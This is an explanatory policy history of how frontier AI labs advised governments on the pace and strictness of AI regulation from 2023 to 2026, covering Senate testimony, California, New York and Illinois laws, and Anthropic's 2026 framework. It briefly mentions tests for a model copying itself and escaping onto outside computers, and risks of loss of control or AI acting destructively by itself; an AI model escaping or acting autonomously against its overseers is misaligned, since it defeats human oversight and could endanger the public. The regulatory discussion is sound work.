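# What frontier AI labs have said about how fast governments must act

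## OpenAI's 2023 case for a regulator before the danger arrives

Frontier AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have repeatedly told governments how quickly to regulate them, and their advice has changed. In 2023 OpenAI asked for a licensing agency. In 2024 Anthropic asked for narrow rules within eighteen months. In 2025 several labs mainly wanted lighter rules and an end to separate state laws. By 2026 Anthropic wanted binding rules and slower AI development, and OpenAI partly agreed.

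Most of this argument has taken place in the United States, where both Congress and the states can make the rules. Congress can legislate for the whole country because the Constitution gives it power over commerce between the states. Each state can also pass its own safety and consumer protection laws, which bind companies that do business there. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can block state laws across a whole field, which is called federal preemption. Until Congress acts, the states are largely free to regulate.

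In 2023 OpenAI wanted early preparation and, for a handful of future models, strict rules. For the most part it did not ask anyone to slow down. How fast governments act, how strict their rules are, and how fast AI advances are separate questions. Congress could pass a law next month that only makes companies publish their test results, or it could wait ten years and then ban whole classes of model. Either law might leave the speed of AI unchanged, since a developer that passes every test can go on building stronger models as quickly as it can buy chips.

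### Altman's testimony of 16 May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) is cautious. Altman wrote that the government "should consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". A licence here means a revocable government permit to build or release a model. Registration is much weaker, because it requires a developer to tell the government about a model but not to ask permission. Altman left the choice between them open. He also asked for a process in which outside experts keep the safety standards up to date, and for international cooperation. The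 written testimony did not propose a new agency or give a date.

Altman went a good deal further aloud. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), has Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asking each witness for two or three reforms they would enact as "queen or king for a day". Altman's were:

1. A new regulator that would license every project above a set level of capability, with the power to revoke a licence and enforce safety standards.
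2. Safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model has to pass before release. One example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency is the only judge of whether a model meets the standards.

Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina pressed Altman on the first point, observing that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too and said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency. Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Altman said it clearly should. Within one morning, Altman had gone from suggesting that government consider licensing or registration to supporting a regulator that could shut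 OpenAI down.

Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for something as broad as AI. Altman replied that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do at the time. He said getting there "may take a long time", and later told the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off.

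The case for acting anyway is that an agency needs staff, tests and legal powers before it can judge a dangerous model. If Congress starts building the agency only once such a model exists, the model will be out before the agency is ready. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added in his written answers to the senators on 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), that disclosure by developers would let officials see where the frontier was heading and design rules ahead of it. He also pointed out that licences are normal in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The senators needed little persuading. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by saying that Congress had missed its moment on social media and had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real".

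Licensing also requires a definition of which models it covers, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman to suggest one. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change over time and would fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, a level of ability above which stricter rules apply, and gave two candidates: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that can help create novel biological agents. At the same hearing, he had told Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri that existing models' power to manipulate and persuade was among the things that worried OpenAI most. Depending on where the line was set, a manipulation threshold might therefore have covered models already on the market, which Altman did not want licensing to do. The June answers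 still listed the definition of the models to be licensed as an open question.

Hawley also raised slowing down. Thousands of people had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had signed it. Altman thought the letter framed the problem wrongly. OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. But Altman saw no use in a "calendar-clock pause", because nobody would know what to do when it ran out. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must meet before training. He still expected that developers would someday find something they did not understand and would have to stop.

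Nobody else at the hearing pushed hard for a pause. Marcus had signed the open letter calling for one mainly to draw attention to the problem, and cared more about delaying mass release until a developer had made a good safety case. Blumenthal said the rest of the world would not wait, and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey said no existing body could enforce a pause.

### IBM's case for the regulators that already exist

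The third witness, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, disagreed about the agency. When Graham asked whether the country needed one for AI, she said, "I don't think so," and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest uses, and no regulation of the technology itself.

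Montgomery's best argument was about speed. She said existing regulators had already made clear that they could act in their own fields, and "we don't want to slow down regulation to address real risks right now". On this view, a new agency could easily delay action, because Congress would have to argue over its powers, fund it and staff it. Meanwhile, AI-written election falsehoods or biased hiring tools would be doing harm that existing authorities might already have the power to stop.

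Senator Chris Coons of Delaware answered that those authorities lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono worried that rules sorted by use might never control the model itself, because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery said "absolutely" when Booker later asked whether one could imagine also needing a specialised, nimble agency.

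IBM and OpenAI were partly talking about different dangers. If the worry is a lender using a biased model next year, a banking regulator is the quicker answer and Montgomery was right. But a banking regulator has no reason to look at a model still in training that might help someone make a pathogen, and Altman wanted the agency for that sort of model. A government could use existing regulators for the first danger and a new agency for the second.

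State law, which would be close to the centre of the labs' requests two years later, barely came up. Marcus said that if Missouri and California had different rules, companies might have to train extra versions of very expensive models. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee noted that Congress had never passed a federal law to preempt state rules, even for online privacy.

### "Governance of superintelligence"

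Six days after the hearing, Altman and the OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short essay, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than human experts in most domains. They thought it "conceivable", though they did not forecast it, that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that governments cannot simply wait for a technology to go wrong and then respond if it might threaten humanity's existence and might arrive that soon.

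They began with coordination among the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project and fold existing efforts into it, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. The second option is the only part of OpenAI's 2023 requests that presents slowing AI as something governments might organise, and it anticipates the 2026 proposals to limit the pace of AI. The essay doesn't specify the rate or how to measure it.

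OpenAI also proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. It would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. OpenAI thought this might be workable because officials could track computing power and energy use. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, then individual countries would put it into law, and the international body would follow "eventually". That body would deal with existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

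The last requirement was the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which the essay called an open research question.

OpenAI deliberately exempted models below a "significant" capability threshold from its proposal. It said companies and open-source projects (those that publish their models for anyone to use and modify) should be free to develop these models without licences or audits. It thought the systems then on sale posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that applying those requirements to them would distract from the models above the threshold.

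The three argued that stopping the development of superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year, and the number of groups trying was growing fast. This argument also counts against OpenAI's own plan. If training keeps getting cheaper and more groups can afford it, a yearly limit on capability becomes harder to enforce for much the same reasons as a ban. Tracking computing power helps only while dangerous models need enough of it to be noticed, and Altman had just told Ossoff that the amount needed would fall.

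### A request without a deadline

The Christian Science Monitor ran the Associated Press report of the hearing, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), under a headline saying that a regulator was "needed ASAP". The article reports Altman's proposal for an agency but no timetable, and neither the testimony nor the essay contains one. Altman said the United States should act first and bring other countries along. The essay opens by saying that it was a good time "to start thinking" about the subject. The June answers add only that companies could make voluntary commitments on testing before any new law took effect.

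OpenAI wanted governments to start quickly but did not say when they should finish. Some vagueness was reasonable, since Altman was unsure when AGI would come. It was also convenient, because without a deadline or a bill, Congress could not be late and nobody could check whether OpenAI would still want a licensing law once the details were written. Altman's message was very different when he testified again in 2025.

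Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) observed that OpenAI and its competitors were asking for smart regulation while their product teams moved as fast as they could. This did not quite contradict Altman's position, since he had asked for rules but turned down a pause. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, told the Associated Press that fear of super-powerful systems was unfounded and drew attention away from discrimination and disinformation that regulators could tackle at once. On that view, preparing early for future models may slow government action on harms people already face. Altman said at the hearing that most of the discussion had rightly gone to current risks, but that some of it should go to later ones.

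### Microsoft and Google on a new agency

Microsoft sided with OpenAI in *Governing AI*, a blueprint dated 25 May 2023. The company argued that agencies and courts should first apply existing law to the ways people use AI, and that many areas needed no new law. For "highly capable" models, it wanted new regulation and licensing, "best implemented by a new government agency". Microsoft went beyond OpenAI's requests by proposing that AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, should run only in licensed data centres, which would have the means to apply a safety brake.

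GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reported remarks in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the licence. Before a company deployed such a model, the agency would learn about the testing, and the model would have to meet safety requirements. Smith's remarks support Altman's plan, but the support is not very independent, because Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI.

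Google disagreed with OpenAI about who should regulate AI. In June the Commerce Department was collecting comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and it received more than 1,400. Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* found that the leading companies agreed regulation was important but disagreed about who should do it. Google favoured a "hub-and-spoke approach", which Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI* contrasted with OpenAI's atomic-energy model. The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body inside the Commerce Department. According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), NIST would issue technical guidance and existing agencies would oversee AI.

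NIST does not regulate anyone, so Google's design is much closer to IBM's than to OpenAI's, and it gives no obvious body the power to block a model before release. It would have been quicker to set up, because all its parts already existed, and milder on the companies building the largest models, including Google.

### Would licensing protect the companies that asked for it?

Licences cost money to get, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance, according to GeekWire, and a start-up might not have that many in total. Marcus warned the senators of regulatory capture, where an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. He said the rules would then look like action while "nothing really happens", and the burden would keep small competitors out. Hawley thought capture was simply what happened to federal agencies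 and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal doubted that an agency would get enough scientific expertise, and said the companies would "run circles" around one that lacked it.

OpenAI responded that start-ups, researchers and open-source projects working below the threshold would be exempt from licensing, although Altman said they would still have to comply with some rules. He told Senator Peter Welch of Vermont that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that it would be a mistake to impose requirements on small companies that only a firm like OpenAI could meet.

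The exemption answers part of the objection, since a start-up building a tutoring app on another company's model would not need a license. But the competitor that matters most to OpenAI is the one trying to catch up, and that company would face the full licensing requirements just as it became a threat. The exemption would also cover fewer companies if officials lowered the computing threshold as algorithms improved. Another concern is who would write the tests. Altman wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had developed for GPT-4, and when Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send names.

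Booker worried about power concentrating in a few companies. Altman conceded that only a small number would ever be able to train frontier models, but saw some benefit in that because the government would have fewer developers to watch. That is a reasonable point about safety, though it is also what a sceptic would expect the market leader to think. OpenAI's support for licensing is therefore weak evidence of self-sacrifice, but this doesn't show that licensing was a bad idea. Drug makers and airlines accept similar barriers because the alternative is worse.

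### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

A better test is how OpenAI responded to a law already in progress. The European Union had been drafting its AI Act since before ChatGPT existed, with heavy duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight for any system classed as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had pressed officials to keep its general-purpose models out of that class. The article came out in June 2023, but most of the lobbying it describes dates from 2022, before Altman made his requests to the Senate.

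Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. That September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the model line behind the first ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", even if customers might use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, and to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

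OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties that included risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed to the result, because Microsoft and Google had been making similar arguments.

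Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now, thought OpenAI was asking politicians for regulation and boasting of its safety measures, then refusing to let anyone write those measures into law as a minimum. OpenAI answered that officials had asked for its views in 2022, and both the draft and the technology had changed a great deal since.

OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels were consistent on paper. In Washington it wanted strict rules for models that did not exist yet and light ones for models on sale, and in Brussels it fought strict rules for models on sale. But OpenAI gave up very little by holding both positions, because the rules it welcomed would bind it at some unknown future date and the rules it resisted would have bound it within a few years. Altman's statements from May 2023 are the hardest to reconcile. Within weeks of telling senators that a regulator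 should be able to close OpenAI down, he told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon took the remark back and said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

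## Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline and what followed it

Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, set a deadline for governments, which OpenAI had not done in its 2023 requests. In *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, Anthropic told governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, saying that the chance to prevent the worst risks in advance was disappearing.

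Anthropic began by describing how quickly models were improving. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems from software projects, Claude 2 solved 1.96% in October 2023, a coding agent called Devin solved 13.5% in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% in October 2024. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to the human expert score of 81.2%.

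Anthropic needed to connect these scores to harm, because fixing software and answering chemistry questions are not dangerous in themselves. Its testers had found that models could already help with many tasks in offensive hacking. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, had found that several models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs. Anthropic conceded that a frontier model still gave someone planning a biological or chemical attack only slightly more help than existing software and the internet did, but said the extra help was growing rapidly.

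Both tests are now too easy to show much about the strongest models, which outscore human experts on GPQA. Progress in coding gives a better idea of the change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and were now writing most of the code at major AI companies.

In 2024, Anthropic didn't know exactly when the dangers would arrive and wanted governments to prepare well before they did. It argued that good rules are hard to design, and that governments that delayed might pass "knee-jerk" ones, presumably after a disaster, that held back useful AI and still failed to prevent much harm.

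### The forecast behind the deadline

Anthropic did not explain why it chose eighteen months, but the figure fits a forecast that Amodei had given in July 2023 to the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman in May. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he advised senators to write policy for the AI that would exist two or three years later. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those figures imply that the effective computing power behind the best models was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year.

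Amodei was most worried about biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply them. Models could supply some, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of these steps within two to three years if progress continued and developers didn't add safeguards.

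That forecast period ended in July 2026, and Anthropic's deadline fell at the end of April 2026. If the forecast was right, the deadline was rather generous, because a government that used all eighteen months would have finished its work when the dangerous period was nearly over.

In his testimony, Amodei also made a much stricter request than Anthropic did in 2024. He wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release, and compared them to cars and airplanes. Legislation could make the tests compulsory, and he suggested that NIST, the standards body Google also favoured, oversee them. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. Altman had rejected a pause two months earlier. Amodei went further by accepting a slowdown, though only as a possible side effect of testing.

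### Published plans, and a reason to make them good

By October 2024 Anthropic had a template for regulation in its own responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023. The policy set a series of capability thresholds. If tests showed that a model had crossed one, Anthropic had to apply specified, stronger security and safety measures. A model below the threshold could go ahead without further delay.

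Nobody outside a company could check whether it kept to such a policy. Anthropic therefore wanted the law to make companies publish their policies and a risk evaluation for each new generation of models, with some means of verifying that both were accurate. A company could meet that requirement with a weak policy, so Anthropic also wanted incentives for good ones. Regulators might list the threats every policy must address, or set a minimum standard for policies. Anthropic was unsure which mechanism would work best. It also wanted the rules to be simple and narrow, since burdensome or illogical ones would turn people against the effort to prevent catastrophes.

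IBM had told the Senate to regulate particular uses of AI. Anthropic thought this made little sense for a general chatbot, which can summarise a document for one customer and help another with an attack. The underlying model is also the easiest for officials to track, because building one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

Anthropic preferred a federal law because it would be the same in every state, could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and hacking, and would strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. But Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, so it wanted to pursue state laws in parallel as a backup. A later federal law could override them.

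### SB 1047: the labs face an actual bill

California had just tested that idea. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described such models as "not yet known to exist". Developers would have had to write safety and security protocols, much like responsible scaling policies. In the version before the legislature in July 2024, the protocols had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and a new state agency would issue guidance on them. The state could also sue a company for large penalties before anyone was harmed.

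Anthropic opposed that version. In a "support if amended" letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked California to:

- drop the new agency;
- let companies decide what goes into their protocols, and sue before any harm only if a company had no protocol, ignored it, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk;
- make the quality of the protocol count in court if a catastrophe did happen;
- give companies 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.

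Anthropic thought the field was too young for officials to know what worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. That is a fair reason for flexible rules, but lawsuits after the fact are poorly suited to this kind of danger. A mass-casualty attack could cost more than the developer could pay, and the threat of damages does little to deter a developer that doesn't believe its model is dangerous.

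The legislature adopted many of the changes, including the removal of the agency. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic (2024) added in the letter that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. It still disliked the role of auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

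OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on the same day. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it supported federal regulation, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the state bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

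The preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's testimony, but OpenAI was asking California to wait for a law Congress was not close to passing. Amodei wrote in his letter that national security might in theory belong with the federal government, but that Congress probably would not act in time. SB 1047 was also milder than what Altman had endorsed in 2023, since it required no licence.

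Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the bill on 26 August. Fortune (2024) quoted him calling it "a tough call" and citing the risk to the public. No other head of a frontier lab supported the bill as plainly, although a social media post commits a company to very little. AI researchers also split, with Geoffrey Hinton in favour and Meta's Yann LeCun against. Businesses outside the labs also thought it was too soon, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" in its letter to Newsom (2024).

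Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of academics and industry experts to recommend an alternative. Anthropic published its eighteen-month deadline about a month after the veto.

### What governments had done by the end of April 2026

When the deadline passed, one state law was in force, a second was signed but not yet binding, and a third was stalled in the legislature. Congress had passed no comprehensive law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported that the White House was instead urging Congress to preempt the state laws.

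| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 30 April 2026 | In force | Signed | No AI text in the bill yet |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

All three are mainly transparency laws. They require developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report incidents, but they don't let the government block a model. Their strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

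SB 53 came out of the work of Newsom's expert group. Ticong (2025), in *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, listed its main parts as public safety frameworks, risk disclosures and whistleblower protection. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The endorsement came late in the bill's progress, since the committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that the state Senate had already passed it 37–0 and that a hearing was three days away. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that in December Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply.

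New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing serious risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, which makes the law easier to update. An earlier version required outside audits, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that requirement disappeared after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Anthropic's *Policy* page says the company advocated for the act but doesn't describe what it did.

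When the deadline passed, Illinois's SB 315 was still a dormant 2025 bill about predatory loans. The proposed AI Safety Measures Act was in another bill, SB 3312, which had been in the Senate since February. The labs were backing competing bills on liability for catastrophes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which experts considered markedly weak on corporate liability, while Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would also make developers liable for serious harm to children.

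Illinois then moved quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment on 11 May replacing the loan bill's text with the AI act. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about who could conduct audits, what the audits should cover and how to protect company secrets.

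Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the act. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report and send it to the state. A company is therefore no longer the only judge of whether it kept its promises, though the auditor cannot stop a release.

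Governments did not do what Anthropic had wanted by its deadline. There was no federal law of the kind it preferred, and the only binding state law, California's, dealt mostly with publication. That law still applied to every large developer doing business in California, so it partly served as the backstop. By July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three laws together as "essentially a national framework".

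### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

By then Anthropic no longer considered transparency enough. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act destructively by itself, but much less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He argued that a law written then could have made companies do a lot of useless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Transparency was the right start, in his view, because it would produce the evidence for more precise laws later.

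Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, discovered thousands of security flaws that nobody had known about. They were in widely used software, including the main operating systems and web browsers. Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so a model that finds thousands of them matters to banks, power companies and armies. Amodei took this as proof that the risks had arrived. He expected biological risks soon and dangerous autonomous behaviour perhaps not long after.

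His 2023 forecast was therefore largely right about timing, but it was more accurate about hacking than about biology, which had worried him most. This gives some support to his claim that the details were hard to predict.

Amodei now wanted regulation like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing and power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which came out alongside the essay, fills in the details. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers:

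- biological weapons;
- offensive hacking;
- loss of control over an AI system;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, it would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a judgement on the risks. A government agency could act if the evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if the developer or the evaluator reported a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

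The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called this sharply different from a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft maker needs approval for a new design before airlines can fly it, but the framework does not clearly require approval for each new model, and much of the agency's power would apply after a release. Anthropic also presented the blocking power as a set of options and said governments could begin with a lighter version. One suggested safeguard against abuse would require the agency to go to court before imposing anything.

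### Could governments hurry without writing the wrong rules?

Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 is in tension with Anthropic's deadline. If detailed rules would probably have missed the real dangers, it is not obvious why governments needed to rush.

Anthropic seems to have wanted a law soon and the details later. In his August 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei wrote that the "key dilemma" of AI regulation was that fast progress made rules urgent but also made good safety practice change too quickly to fix in law. He proposed adaptable rules that would require a safety process without dictating its contents. He added that prescriptive rules, like those in aerospace, might make sense in as little as two to three years. His essay proposing an aviation-style regime came out 22 months after the letter.

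Amodei wrote that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort while major risks were missing from the list. A company can rewrite such a policy in a few weeks, but Congress could take years to fix the same problem in a statute.

Amodei's July 2023 testimony fits this account less easily. He asked Congress to require models to pass tests before release, which is close to his 2026 proposal, and named hacking among the dangers to test for first. He also warned that the science of testing was in its infancy, so he may have later decided that the tests were not ready. But the essay describes transparency as Anthropic's conclusion about that period and does not mention that he had asked for more.

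It also gives two reasons for starting with transparency. One is that nobody knew enough to write better rules. The other is political. Amodei says measures of this kind were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". Newsom's veto partly supports the political explanation, but California's legislature had been willing to consider a stronger bill, and Anthropic was among those asking for a weaker one.

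Waiting also delayed building the institutions needed to oversee AI. Anthropic's 2026 framework concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Such a group takes time to build, as does an agency like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023. A law passed in 2024 could have set up a small agency and begun regular audits while leaving the technical standards for later. Some early audits would have tested for the wrong things, as Anthropic feared, but by the time of Mythos Preview the government would have had experienced staff who could change the tests. Anthropic asked California to remove such an agency from its bill in 2024, two years before asking Congress to give one the power to act against unsafe models.

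## The 2025 case for lighter rules and one national standard

Donald Trump returned to the White House less than three months after Anthropic set its eighteen-month deadline. He cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI and asked the public for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, explicitly backed federal preemption of state AI laws in their replies, according to Just Security. Both labs wanted the federal government to override state laws quickly, but were much less urgent about binding federal rules.

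### What the labs told the White House

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed on the company's behalf that AI companies give the federal government access and information in exchange for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills introduced in the states that year. The Commerce Department would run the scheme on a "purely voluntary" basis, whereas companies could not have opted out of the licensing agency Altman proposed. Companies that joined would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

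The labs' best argument for a single set of rules is that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. Labs won't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Labs would also face up to fifty different sets of definitions and filings. But the count of 781 covered proposals on every AI-related subject, and most state bills never become law. Different rules also don't always conflict. For example, a developer that reports a serious incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline.

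In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google called rules for frontier models "properly a federal prerogative" and based its argument on expertise. It wanted the federal government to be able to test models where it has "unique expertise", such as national security, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That expertise is a strong reason for federal testing, since no state has a nuclear weapons laboratory to consult, but a weaker reason to stop states from collecting safety plans and incident reports, which takes no classified knowledge. Google also wanted the federal evaluations to be voluntary, so a company could have declined the testing that was supposed to make state rules unnecessary.

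Google's position had changed less than OpenAI's because Google had never asked for a licensing agency. It still wanted existing regulators to handle particular uses of AI. It also opposed broad disclosure requirements and said developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* objected that this limit on responsibility would excuse Google even if someone used a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

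In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that Lehane considered roughly level with several American ones. He took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and argued that state laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He's probably right about enforcement, but the same is true of federal laws, so his argument supports light rules at every level of government and gives no particular reason to prefer federal laws to state ones.

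Meta used the China argument differently, to defend openly released models, which anyone can download. It devoted most of its submission to that defense and warned that export controls on these models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Its clearest complaint about the states came later in the year, in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Meta paid for. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said that states had introduced about 1,100 AI bills in 2025 and that the resulting patchwork would be hard to comply with.

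Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. Platformer reported that Anthropic's testers had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intentions were plainly malicious. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to evaluate such models quickly, whether foreign or American.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after asking senators for a licensing agency, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he did not mention licences or a regulator. He wrote that OpenAI was now "confident" of reaching AGI during Trump's presidency, and that an American-led version of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one.

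Altman had intended licensing to apply as AI approached AGI, which he now expected within four years. By his earlier reasoning, the case for starting work on an agency had become much stronger.

Altman took a different position before the senators. When the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). He said that if rules kept American companies from the data, chips or products they needed, people would use something better from a company without such rules. Europeans already got some OpenAI products months late because of the approval process there. When Cruz asked how America could stay ahead of China, Altman's list included "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

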